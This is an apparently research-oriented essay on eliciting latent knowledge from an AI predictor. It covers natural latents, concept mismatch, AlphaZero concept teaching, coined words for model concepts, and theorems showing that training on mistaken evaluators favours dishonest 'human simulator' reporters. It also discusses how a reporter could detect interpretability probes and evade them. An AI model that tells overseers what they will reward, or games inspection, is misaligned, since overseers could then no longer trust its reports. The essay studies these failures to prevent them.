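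A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is roughly a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the detailed motions in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B if and only if A also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes A. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. To be recoverable from any latent Bob might use, A must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

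Suppose two cameras in the vault photograph the pedestal, and each lens has its own random pattern of dust. Whether there is a stone on the pedestal is a natural latent, because either photograph shows it and nothing else connects the two. If Bob's latent explains why the photographs agree, it must encode whether there is a stone, however alien the rest of his model is.

Suppose Alice's latent records both the stone and the dust on the left lens. Redundancy fails because the right-hand photograph doesn't show the dust. Bob can explain the connection between the photographs with the stone alone, so his latent won't reveal the dust recorded in Alice's. Mediation fails if Bob only stores a huge table of how often each pair of photographs occurs. He then predicts as well as Alice but has no latent from which anyone could recover hers.

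Mediation and redundancy can hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

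Agreement is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. About 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view, which is very little for a million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty. A reader replied that this may be realistic, since one short paper can change how scientists think about a field. The paper later added a bound for latents built in one particular way, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

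For the vault, the main obstacle is redundancy. "There is something that looks like a diamond" is a natural latent for the two photographs, but "there is a diamond" is not, because a good fake would produce the same photographs. The theorem therefore guarantees only that Alice and Bob share a concept of the appearance, which is the concept a human simulator needs. To extend the guarantee to the diamond itself, the overseers would need at least two observable parts of the world that each distinguish a diamond from a fake, such as a heat probe and a laboratory test, and they would have to agree with the predictor about both. The guarantee would still fail if a plan could fool every sensor.

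*Why Care About Natural Latents?* grants that a network's ontology could in principle be so different from ours that no faithful mapping exists, but treats this as unlikely. Even everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably require more complicated structures made of several latents, and the paper treats the theorem as a tool for building them. Still, the theorem's conditions are the same whether Bob is a person or a network. If they are met, the comparison doesn't require Alice and Bob to share a human nature.

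### How far parity breaks

We can measure a mismatch by how much uncertainty about a question remains for someone who knows everything the predictor uses to make its predictions. In the pedestal example, the overseers begin with one bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. The finer concept reduces this to zero, while the sparkle concept leaves it at one bit. The measure must exclude raw inputs that the predictor never uses, since a full description of a plan might settle whether the diamond is gone even if the predictor never computes the answer.

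The same measure applies to people. A witness who was looking the other way leaves us as uncertain as before, and a colour-blind witness may be able to tell us where the getaway car went but not whether it was red or green. If a machine's concepts were totally different from ours, its states would do little to reduce our uncertainty about any question people care about. That is hard to believe of a network that accurately predicts footage of doors, stones and people, because its states have to vary with whatever changes the picture.

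*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an informal essay, makes the reasonable guess that a machine's perceptual concepts, such as "this diamond", will differ little from ours. Modern physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' theories of matter, but people still recognise dogs in much the same way. The essay expects much stranger concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics, and in specialised activities such as chess, where even people invent concepts, like "pawn", that they would not otherwise need. The guess about perceptual concepts assumes that the machine has already learned to pick out the same things as we do. A predictor may never learn to distinguish diamonds from perfect fakes if it gains nothing by doing so.

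So parity fails gradually, and sooner for some questions than for others. If a thief uses physics that nobody has discovered, there may be no way to put the predictor's representation of his method into terms the overseers understand. But the predictor might also represent where the diamond went, and the overseers could understand that.

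## What can be done when a machine's concept has no human counterpart?

People have had this problem with one another, most clearly in the history of science. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn often found passages in old texts that seemed to make no sense. Other readers blamed the writer's confusion, but Kuhn recalled in *The Road since Structure* that the passages made sense once he recovered the older meanings of some of their words. For example, "energy element" in the physicist Max Planck's early papers sounds like an indivisible packet of energy, because physicists later came to believe in such packets. Before 1907, Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range, like the marks on a ruler.

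Kuhn called such pairs of theories incommensurable, meaning that no common language could fully express both. Yet he evidently came to understand the older theories. If people can understand ideas they can't translate, the overseers of the vault might be able to understand the predictor's ideas too.

### Learning a language without translating it

Putnam thought Kuhn's position was incoherent. He argued that if Galileo's notions were really untranslatable, we could see Galileo only as an animal responding to stimuli. He also objected that the people who call these notions incommensurable with ours then describe them at length. Davidson had made much the same complaint about Whorf's account of Hopi.

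Kuhn replied that people can learn a language without being able to translate it into their own. Sankey (1991) defended this reply in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*. Translation is a relation between two languages and fails if one cannot express what the other can, whereas understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and people who grow up bilingual can follow a conversation in either language without translating it into the other.

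Kuhn thought that Quine described his linguist as translating a language when she was really learning it. She could come to use "gavagai" just as the villagers do and still find that no English phrase means quite the same. Kuhn also thought that when communication breaks down, people usually have no workable interpretation, whereas Quine expected them to have several. Quine could still ask what fact makes her "gavagai" mean the same as theirs, so Kuhn's points don't refute him. But they do help with mismatch, where the worry is that no translation fits.

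The learner can usually get some help from everyday language. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly given off by burning things, could not translate all their terms into those of chemists who believed in oxygen, but both sides could say that the candle had gone out. Peter Achinstein objected that, on Kuhn's view, students would have to learn a new theory as a child learns to speak, by watching what people do in laboratories, but in practice teachers explain new terms in words the students already know. Sankey answered that a shared everyday language makes the learning much easier but doesn't guarantee that every new term can be defined in it. Some terms may make sense only within the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later held that scientists could make and understand certain statements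 only after a particular theory had been introduced.

One could still say that no idea is permanently untranslatable, since a language can always add words. Sankey granted this but considered it trivial, because a language that can grow without limit can eventually express anything. It is less clear whether every language can already express whatever any other can. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, notes that linguists have proposed counterexamples, though these are often hard to interpret. The overseers don't need to settle that dispute, because if English has no word for something the predictor tracks, they can coin one. The hard part will be learning what the new word means.

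Only some people would have to learn the machine's concept. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) describes how, in the 1960s and 1970s, Kuhn compared scientists on opposite sides of a revolution to language communities whose members work to become translators. A few engineers who had learned the predictor's concepts could likewise advise overseers who hadn't, much as Putnam relied on people who could tell elms from beeches.

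But a child has speakers to imitate, and they correct her mistakes. The predictor doesn't talk, so engineers would have to show people situations in which some internal state is active, and then test whether those people can recognise new ones.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers could still read many human chess concepts off its internal states.

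In any position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared its activations along the preferred continuation with its activations along worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be these activations at step t. They looked for a vector v, with as many entries as possible equal or close to zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector may represent something the preferred plan has more of, like space or active pieces. Reversing the inequality gives vectors that may represent what the plan avoids.

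The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program in the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of a concept and checked whether it then did better in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they compared how well they could rebuild each remaining concept's vector from the activation patterns that AlphaZero's games and human games produce. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently give the better result.

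Four grandmasters who have all held world titles then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
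| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four after it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure, in which a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before a lesson on a concept that involved preferring space to material,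 but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

Nobody translated these concepts, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common and that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they did so the way Kuhn said people learn a language, by picking up from examples how to handle new cases.

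The evidence is thin. It comes from four grandmasters, and "solved" means only that they chose AlphaZero's move. They may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They also taught the concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved more than when it was trained on random positions from the program's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. But they noticed that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

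Chess is also a favourable case because the players share a board, rules and an aim with AlphaZero, and the researchers kept only concepts they could already teach to another network. The overseers of the vault share much less with the predictor. They might learn from examples to recognise when one of its states is active and still not know what that state means for the diamond.

### New words for machine concepts

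Chess players have names for common tactics, such as forks and pins, so that they don't have to describe them every time. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed coining words for machine concepts in the same way. They also hoped that unfamiliar words would prompt researchers to check whether a machine's concept matches a human one. Researchers who find a state that responds to favourable reviews and call it "sentiment" tend to assume that it matches the human idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can name a concept without understanding it.

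Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They put the word in a set of prompts, pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjust only the word's vector until the model favours the preferred responses. In one experiment, they investigated what Gemma, a Google model, treats as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained a new word, "good-M", on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and an "extremely good-M" response, Gemma wrote effusive prose, but when they asked for an "extremely not good-M" response, it refused to provide unsafe recipes.

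On average, Gemma scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But Hewitt and colleagues could use the word in new sentences, including a negative one they hadn't trained it for, and the results reflected Gemma's tendency to score refusals low.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer version of Gemma to explain such words. They trained one word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, which included "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity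 with both models but not with people.

To measure how good an explanation is, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word. If b is the model's usual score on some measure, t is the score of the training examples and x is the score with the explanation, the explanation closes

(x − b) / (t − b)

of the gap. The training examples for brevity averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closes (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. Across seven concepts, the trained words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which another model put together from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%.

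These results are encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, so they already knew what a correct explanation would look like. For a concept that only the machine had, they would have to rely on the substitution test. "Lack" does fairly well on that test but would mislead anyone who read it. An overseer needs to know whether a reader of the explanation can predict what the machine will do, which is closer to what the grandmasters had to show with new puzzles. A coined word gives people something to ask about, but they still have to learn its meaning from examples.

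### The jade in the vault

Some concepts may be too hard for anyone to learn, or the overseers may not have time to learn them. The reporter could still answer the questions that the missing concept doesn't affect, and warn the overseers about the others. A 2022 online discussion of ELK includes an example of how this might work.

Suppose the year is 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and the vault holds a lump of jadeite. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals and predicts that a plan will turn the jadeite into nephrite. The overseers ask whether the jade will still be there. "Yes" is correct by their concept of jade, but it leaves out the change, and they may need jadeite without yet knowing it.

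The proposed reporter checks whether the answer would change under the different ways people might later sharpen their concept. Here 1 stands for yes and 0 for no.

| Question | If "jade" means jadeite | If it means nephrite | If it means either | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the jade still there? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Is the pedestal empty? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the first question it is (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 2/9, close to 1/4, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. So the reporter should answer yes, but warn that this answer leaves out something the overseers have no concept for. It can answer no to the second question without a warning.

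A reporter that simply adopts the sharper concept can mislead people with a true answer. Suppose people use "water" for both water and moonshine, and a robber swaps their bottle of moonshine for a bottle of real water. If they ask whether the bottle of water is still there, a reporter that uses the word as later generations will use it can truthfully answer yes, and the owners will conclude that nothing has happened.

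The proposal also suggests giving more weight to readings that people are more likely to adopt. If the readings that make the answer yes have a total weight of p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a reporter in 1763 had foreseen that people would go on calling both minerals jade, and had put 99% of the weight on "either" and 1% on "jadeite". The variance would have been 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the reporter would probably have given no warning. That would suit an owner who wanted an ornament, but not one who needed jadeite. The variance measures how unsettled a word's meaning is, but the overseers need to know whether the difference matters to them.

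Engineers could train a reporter to give these warnings by having experts who know about both minerals write answers for people who don't. Those answers would include correct warnings about distinctions we have already drawn. We don't know whether the reporter would also warn us about distinctions that nobody has drawn, for the same reason that ELK is hard in general.

Another worry, from the same source as the jade example, is that warnings would multiply as predictors improved. Ignoring the warnings would mean giving up oversight, but overseers who rejected every plan that came with one might be left with only the plans that human experts could have devised, and the AI would then be of little use.

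This dilemma is probably less severe than it looks, because the warnings apply to answers rather than to plans. A plan can rely on a mechanism that nobody understands and still leave the jade on the pedestal under every reading. People often accept help on these terms. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can still understand the answer when she asks whether she will wake up. Much depends on whether the questions that matter most to people are usually like hers.

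### Must a translation cover every case?

The jade procedure yields only a partial translation. Some people have argued that this is unsafe, because a reporter needs a correct boundary between yes and no for every possible case. The issue came up in another online exchange, about whether any method could safely extend human concepts from a limited set of labelled examples.

Suppose some method always produced a reporter that answered yes only when yes was right, and that settled at least one new case. Engineers could add that case to the training data and run the method again, repeating this until the reporter had apparently settled every case. Some of these cases would depend on human values that nobody had put into the data. Proponents of this argument took this as a sign that no such method exists, though they admitted they had no proof. One reader answered that a method can keep settling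 new cases forever without ever settling them all. For example, a program that classifies articles could always handle a slightly longer one by deleting a blank space from the end, but never learn to classify an article with new content.

One of the people behind the argument added that without a true boundary there would be no fact for the reporter to get right, so nobody could guarantee that it was safe. Another reader answered that the boundary need not cover every case. If a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the reporter can report that the question is ambiguous. An AI that looks for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe will then avoid that one. Similarly, we don't need to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules counts as a person to make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano.

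This answer seems right. There is no exact moment when evening becomes night, but midnight is certainly night. People often rely on clear cases like this, and it would be unfair to require sharper boundaries for a machine's concepts.

A better objection to partial translation is that the reporter has to identify which cases are clear. One participant imagined a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. All its organs would work, and an owner who didn't know that biological molecules can be left-handed or right-handed would think it was healthy. But the dog would starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Carrying the dog into another room is also a simple geometrical change, but it is harmless, as is turning the diamond into its mirror image. To identify which of these changes calls for a warning, a reporter needs information about what people want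 from a dog or a diamond, and a training set of ordinary dogs would provide little of it. The owner could avoid the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but she would have to think of the question.

So strange concepts need not put a machine in a worse position than a human expert. If people can learn a concept from examples, as the grandmasters may have done, they can understand the machine roughly as Kuhn understood Planck. They can also do without the concept when the answer to their question doesn't depend on it, as the patient does without her anaesthetist's concepts. In both cases the comparison with human communication holds again. It fails when the overseers can neither learn the concept nor tell which answers depend on it. A human surgeon who understood the mirror-image operation would mention that the dog would starve, because she would know without being told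 that its owner wanted it to live.

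## Does training make indeterminacy more harmful for machines than for people?

Even if the predictor has a concept of diamonds exactly like ours, a reporter might not use it. People can usually ignore alternative interpretations of one another's words, because they gain nothing by deciding that a neighbour's "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts. But engineers who train a reporter search a huge number of possible reporters for one that scores well. If a wrong interpretation of the predictor scores better than the right one, the search will tend to find it.

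### Cheap truth

The 2022 online discussion that supplied the jade example uses terms from logic to describe this danger. A teacher answers questions about the vault, and engineers reward the reporter for agreeing with her. The reporter has a dictionary that pairs English words with the predictor's internal states. Suppose the engineers could guarantee that the reporter answers yes exactly when a sentence is true according to its dictionary. The reporter still might not be a direct translator, because the guarantee doesn't determine which dictionary it has.

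Suppose a thief fools the teacher, so she says that the diamond is in the vault. Her answer is false under a dictionary that pairs "diamond" with the predictor's states for diamonds, but true under one that pairs it with the states for pictures of diamonds. Training to match her answers therefore favours the second dictionary.

As in Putnam's argument, one can easily make any consistent set of sentences true by choosing a dictionary that reinterprets their words, given enough things for the words to refer to, and a large network has plenty of states to refer to. The discussion's example is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor that makes it true. Its answers are never false by its own dictionary, but it is as useless as a human simulator. It could even use a new dictionary for every question.

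More questions would help to some extent, because two internal states that happen to coincide will often differ in some new situation. Engineers can also penalise complicated dictionaries. But a dictionary that makes all the teacher's answers true also makes their logical consequences true, so a question whose answer follows from earlier ones can't expose a bad dictionary. Larger predictors also have more states to choose from, while the teacher's time is limited.

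When people translate between two human languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation. But when a reporter is trained to interpret a predictor, only the teacher gives feedback, and the predictor has no way to signal that the reporter has misinterpreted it.

### Sixteen rules for one question

A small example shows how much damage a single wrong answer from the teacher can do. Let P be the claim that the diamond is in the vault, and C the claim that the camera shows it there. Suppose the predictor correctly represents whether each claim is true, and the reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" depends only on P and C. Each claim can be true or false, which gives four situations. The reporter can answer yes or no in each, so it could follow any of 2⁴ = 16 rules.

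In easy training cases, P and C agree. The teacher answers yes when the diamond is there and on camera, and no when it is neither. Four of the sixteen rules fit both answers.

| Answer yes if | There, on camera | There, not on camera | Gone, still on camera | Gone, not on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both P and C | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either P or C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

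Now a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The teacher is fooled and answers yes. Only C and "either" fit this answer, so a single wrong answer rules out P, the honest rule. If she had noticed the photograph and answered no, P and "both" would have remained. A correct answer in one more case, with the diamond in place and the lens covered, would then have singled out P.

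When more facts could matter, many more rules fit the teacher's answers. If n yes-or-no facts could matter, there are 2ⁿ situations, and answers about k of them leave 2 to the power (2ⁿ − k) possible rules. Ten facts give 1,024 situations, so a teacher who covered 1,000 of them would still leave 2²⁴ possible rules, or about 16.8 million.

The example is harsher than real training, which doesn't discard a reporter for one disagreement. Suppose a reporter loses one point for each disagreement, and the honest rule starts five points ahead because it is simpler. It would still be ahead after disagreeing with one fooled teacher, but not after disagreeing with six. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues worry less about wrong labels than about what happens when no labels are wrong. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, and training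 a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong. Engineers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases, then recheck them or throw them out.

### What a protest would add

A human speaker in the predictor's position could correct the mistake. Suppose a guard sees the theft and reports it in a language the owners don't speak. Their interpreter, who has seen only the video, tells them the guard says the diamond is safe. When the guard sees the owners relax, she will make it clear this isn't what she meant. The owners will then go and look, and correct their records.

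This difference between guards and predictors concerns evidence, not indeterminacy in Quine's sense, because the teacher could have learned the truth by opening the vault. The guard's protest would not have persuaded Quine, since it is one more utterance to translate, and each rival manual would translate it.

So the difference may not help the sceptic. To call the teacher's label wrong, we have to assume that "the diamond is in the vault" means something that the theft made false. A sceptic who thinks nothing settles what the sentence means can't assume this.

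Training also can't favour one interpretation over another if both always give the same answers, as with undetached diamond parts and Putnam's permutations, because they get the same score. It can exploit only reinterpretations that turn a false report into a true one, and those are easier to rule out. The owners would not accept a photograph from a jeweller in exchange for their diamond, so the rule that follows the camera fits only the labels, not the way the owners use the word "diamond".

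The sceptic would have a stronger case if two translation manuals could fit every fact about the predictor and its overseers and still give conflicting answers about the diamond. Two people in this position could agree to use one of the manuals, or to stop relying on the question. A reporter trained on labels would probably follow whichever manual agreed with the teacher more often, so the indeterminacy would be worse in a machine than in a human witness. But neither Quine nor Putnam gave a convincing example of two such manuals disagreeing about something this ordinary.

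### Mistakes that a machine can learn

Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Friedl and colleagues made this precise in the first of their two main theorems. In their setup, an evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, rewards an agent for giving the answer the evaluator rates most likely. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is called an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is one kind. An agent is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest expected reward under every change of conditions considered.

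Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Mistakes are learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true.

Suppose that after a certain kind of plan the diamond is gone 90% of the time, but the evaluator says it is still there 80% of the time. An agent that answers "gone" earns its reward in only 20% of these cases, so it does much better by answering "still there". Random slips don't have this effect. If the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time whatever has happened to the diamond, the chance that the evaluator says "gone" is

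0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and the honest answer still pays best. The fooled teacher in the sixteen-rule example did so much damage because hers was the only label for that situation.

Their other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. An agent that aims to give true answers and an evaluation simulator, which aims to match the evaluator, then perform equally well throughout training and differ only later. If the training method does not favour either of two agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. This result is weaker than the theorem about learnable mistakes, which shows that training will go wrong.

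Both theorems set aside ontology mismatch. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the best answer depend on the state of the environment, and that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly, not through anything else that influences the reward. These conditions fit a reporter that only answers questions, but they fit less well if its answers determine which plans the vault carries out. The proof covers almost all, but not all, environments that meet these conditions.

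These results give little support to a sceptic about meaning, because they assume that an honest answer exists and show that training may fail to produce it. The second theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. It does not cover methods in which engineers have some other reason to prefer one agent, such as what they found inside it.

Even a correct label can count against an honest reporter if the predictor is mistaken. Suppose the predictor represents the diamond as gone when it is still there. The honest answer is "gone", but a teacher who has checked the vault will mark it wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that, in suitable environments, honest and true answers coincide once an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the truth. Better predictors should therefore lead to fewer honest answers being marked wrong for this reason. They won't help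 with the evaluator's own mistakes, because a more capable agent will also be better at predicting those.

The mathematics does not assume that the agent is a machine. One of the paper's examples is a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes. If his reward for each call depends on an infallible video review, his best policy is to say what he believes. But if the review were regularly wrong about one corner of the pitch, a referee who had noticed this and cared only about the reward would start to call what he expected the review to show there.

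### Inferring what a guard wants

People also work out what others want, and here there is a formal result that seems to prove far too much. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. People often fail to do what would get them what they want, so the machine has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. If π is a full description of what she does in every situation, any pair with

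p(R) = π

fits her behaviour perfectly.

Suppose a guard locks the vault every night. At least four explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The diamond to be safe | She does what will achieve it |
| The diamond to be stolen | She does the opposite of what would achieve it |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes whichever action she values most at that moment |

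The explanation that she wants a theft is an instance of a general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both her aims and her competence leaves her behaviour unchanged. Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation.

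Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original, because it needs little more than two minus signs. The explanation in which she wants nothing is close to the shortest possible, because it consists of little more than her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to describe all her biases and lapses, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this without proving it.

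Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer one another's aims from behaviour all the time, and that their result applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, people might assume that someone who locks a door usually wants it shut. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, and hope that engineers can find a small set of them to build into machines.

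So people's success shows that the task is possible, but only with help that a machine doesn't get from observation and a preference for simplicity alone. Even between people, this help is imperfect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

In ELK the roles are reversed, and people have to interpret the machine. The assumptions people share are mostly about other people. They can reasonably guess that a guard who locks a door wants it shut, but that assumption doesn't help them identify which of a predictor's states represents the diamond. Overseers will need other assumptions for that, which may not be innate.

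This result is closer to Quine's than the case of the fooled teacher is, since no further behaviour would settle what the guard wants. Like Quine's, it is based only on behaviour. Examining her brain might well distinguish a guard who plans from one who follows a fixed routine. It might not distinguish a guard who wants the diamond safe from one who wants it stolen but chooses the actions that least serve that aim, because a mechanism that picks the action with the highest value can equally be described as picking the one with the lowest value on a reversed scale. Either description is harmless if used whole, like Fahrenheit or Celsius, but a machine that took only the aim from the second description and planned normally would try to help her by arranging a theft.

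### Witnesses who aim to please

People, like machines, can give the answers that others reward. A witness may notice which answers make the detective nod, and employees learn not to tell some managers that a project is late. This can be very hard to detect from outside. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of a group whose members mostly follow a common routine. Some have never formed a judgement of their own, while others have formed one but have been silenced or keep it to themselves. Even if an observer knew that 60 people out of 100 had formed a judgement and that 20 of them were acting on it, the group's conduct alone wouldn't reveal how many of the other 40 had been silenced and how many were holding back. Overseers of machines face a similar gap in the evidence, though this is a model rather than a study of real witnesses.

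There is still a large difference of degree. The witness learned the word "diamond" long before she met the detective, from people who had no interest in his case. His nods may change what she tells him, but they probably won't change what she means by the word. A reporter trained from scratch on a teacher's answers has no other source for its words. One built from a language model falls in between. It starts with a use of "diamond" learned from human writing, though enough wrong labels could presumably still teach it to answer according to what the camera shows.

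A detective can also encourage honesty, for example by checking one witness's story against another's. An auctioneer can do so more neatly by taking sealed bids and charging the highest bidder only the second-highest bid, because nobody can then do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires more. The auction has to reward honest bidders immediately, whereas the overseers want a reporter that keeps answering honestly when no reward depends on its answer.

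### Letting the predictor object

Unlike the detective, engineers can also look inside the speaker. This might supply the missing objection from the predictor's side. The predictor's states may differ between a situation where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen, even if the two look identical on camera. If they do, a direct translator's answer will differ too, but a human simulator's won't. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses several attempts to exploit this.

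The simplest approach is to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the predictor knows.

A proposal by Abram Demski comes closer to letting the predictor's own computation reveal a misreading. Engineers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "still there" to "gone", then rerun the rest of the computation and ask the reporter further questions. If the answers no longer make sense together, for example because the reporter says the diamond is gone but the jeweller will find it on the pedestal tomorrow, the reporter has probably misread the state. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could detect the interference, treat it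 as a coded description of an imaginary situation, and answer as a person would about that situation. This worst case is a sufficient objection for an organisation that wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a reporter.

Inspection has a more basic limit, which closely resembles Putnam's argument. Researchers often test whether a network carries out an algorithm by looking for a map from its internal states to the algorithm's steps. To check the map, they copy part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

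They also tested this on a task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence. In "Ann and Ben found a diamond, and Ben gave it to", for example, the next word should be "Ann". Their maps scored perfectly with language models that had random weights and so had not learned anything.

The problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which do little more than rotate and stretch the space of states. But they may then miss information that a network stores in other ways, and there is evidence that networks do store some that way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In their experiments, however, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. A simple map is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the algorithm, roughly as Lewis took natural referents to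 be better candidates than gerrymandered ones.

The same trick would presumably work on a brain. With a sufficiently complicated map, a neuroscientist could match the brain states of someone who has never played chess to the rules of the game, and nobody would conclude that she knows them. So the maps must be restricted for people as well as machines. The restriction matters more in practice for machines, because a reporter is a map that engineers find by searching for a high score. Christiano and colleagues warn that where a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's states, the structure that researchers hope to find in the predictor can easily come from the reporter instead.

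A network's history may help to narrow down the maps. One suggestion in the 2022 discussion was to follow each of the predictor's concepts from the point in training where it first appears, much as one can trace the name "Neptune" back to the astronomers who introduced it. Engineers can save a copy of the predictor at every stage of training, which is impossible with a human witness. Several contest entries proposed a similar method, training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors so that each reporter needs only a small adjustment. This works badly if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of making predictions. The reporter would need a whole new translation straight away, even if the new method had little influence on the output at first, and imitating a human might be easier to add than that translation.

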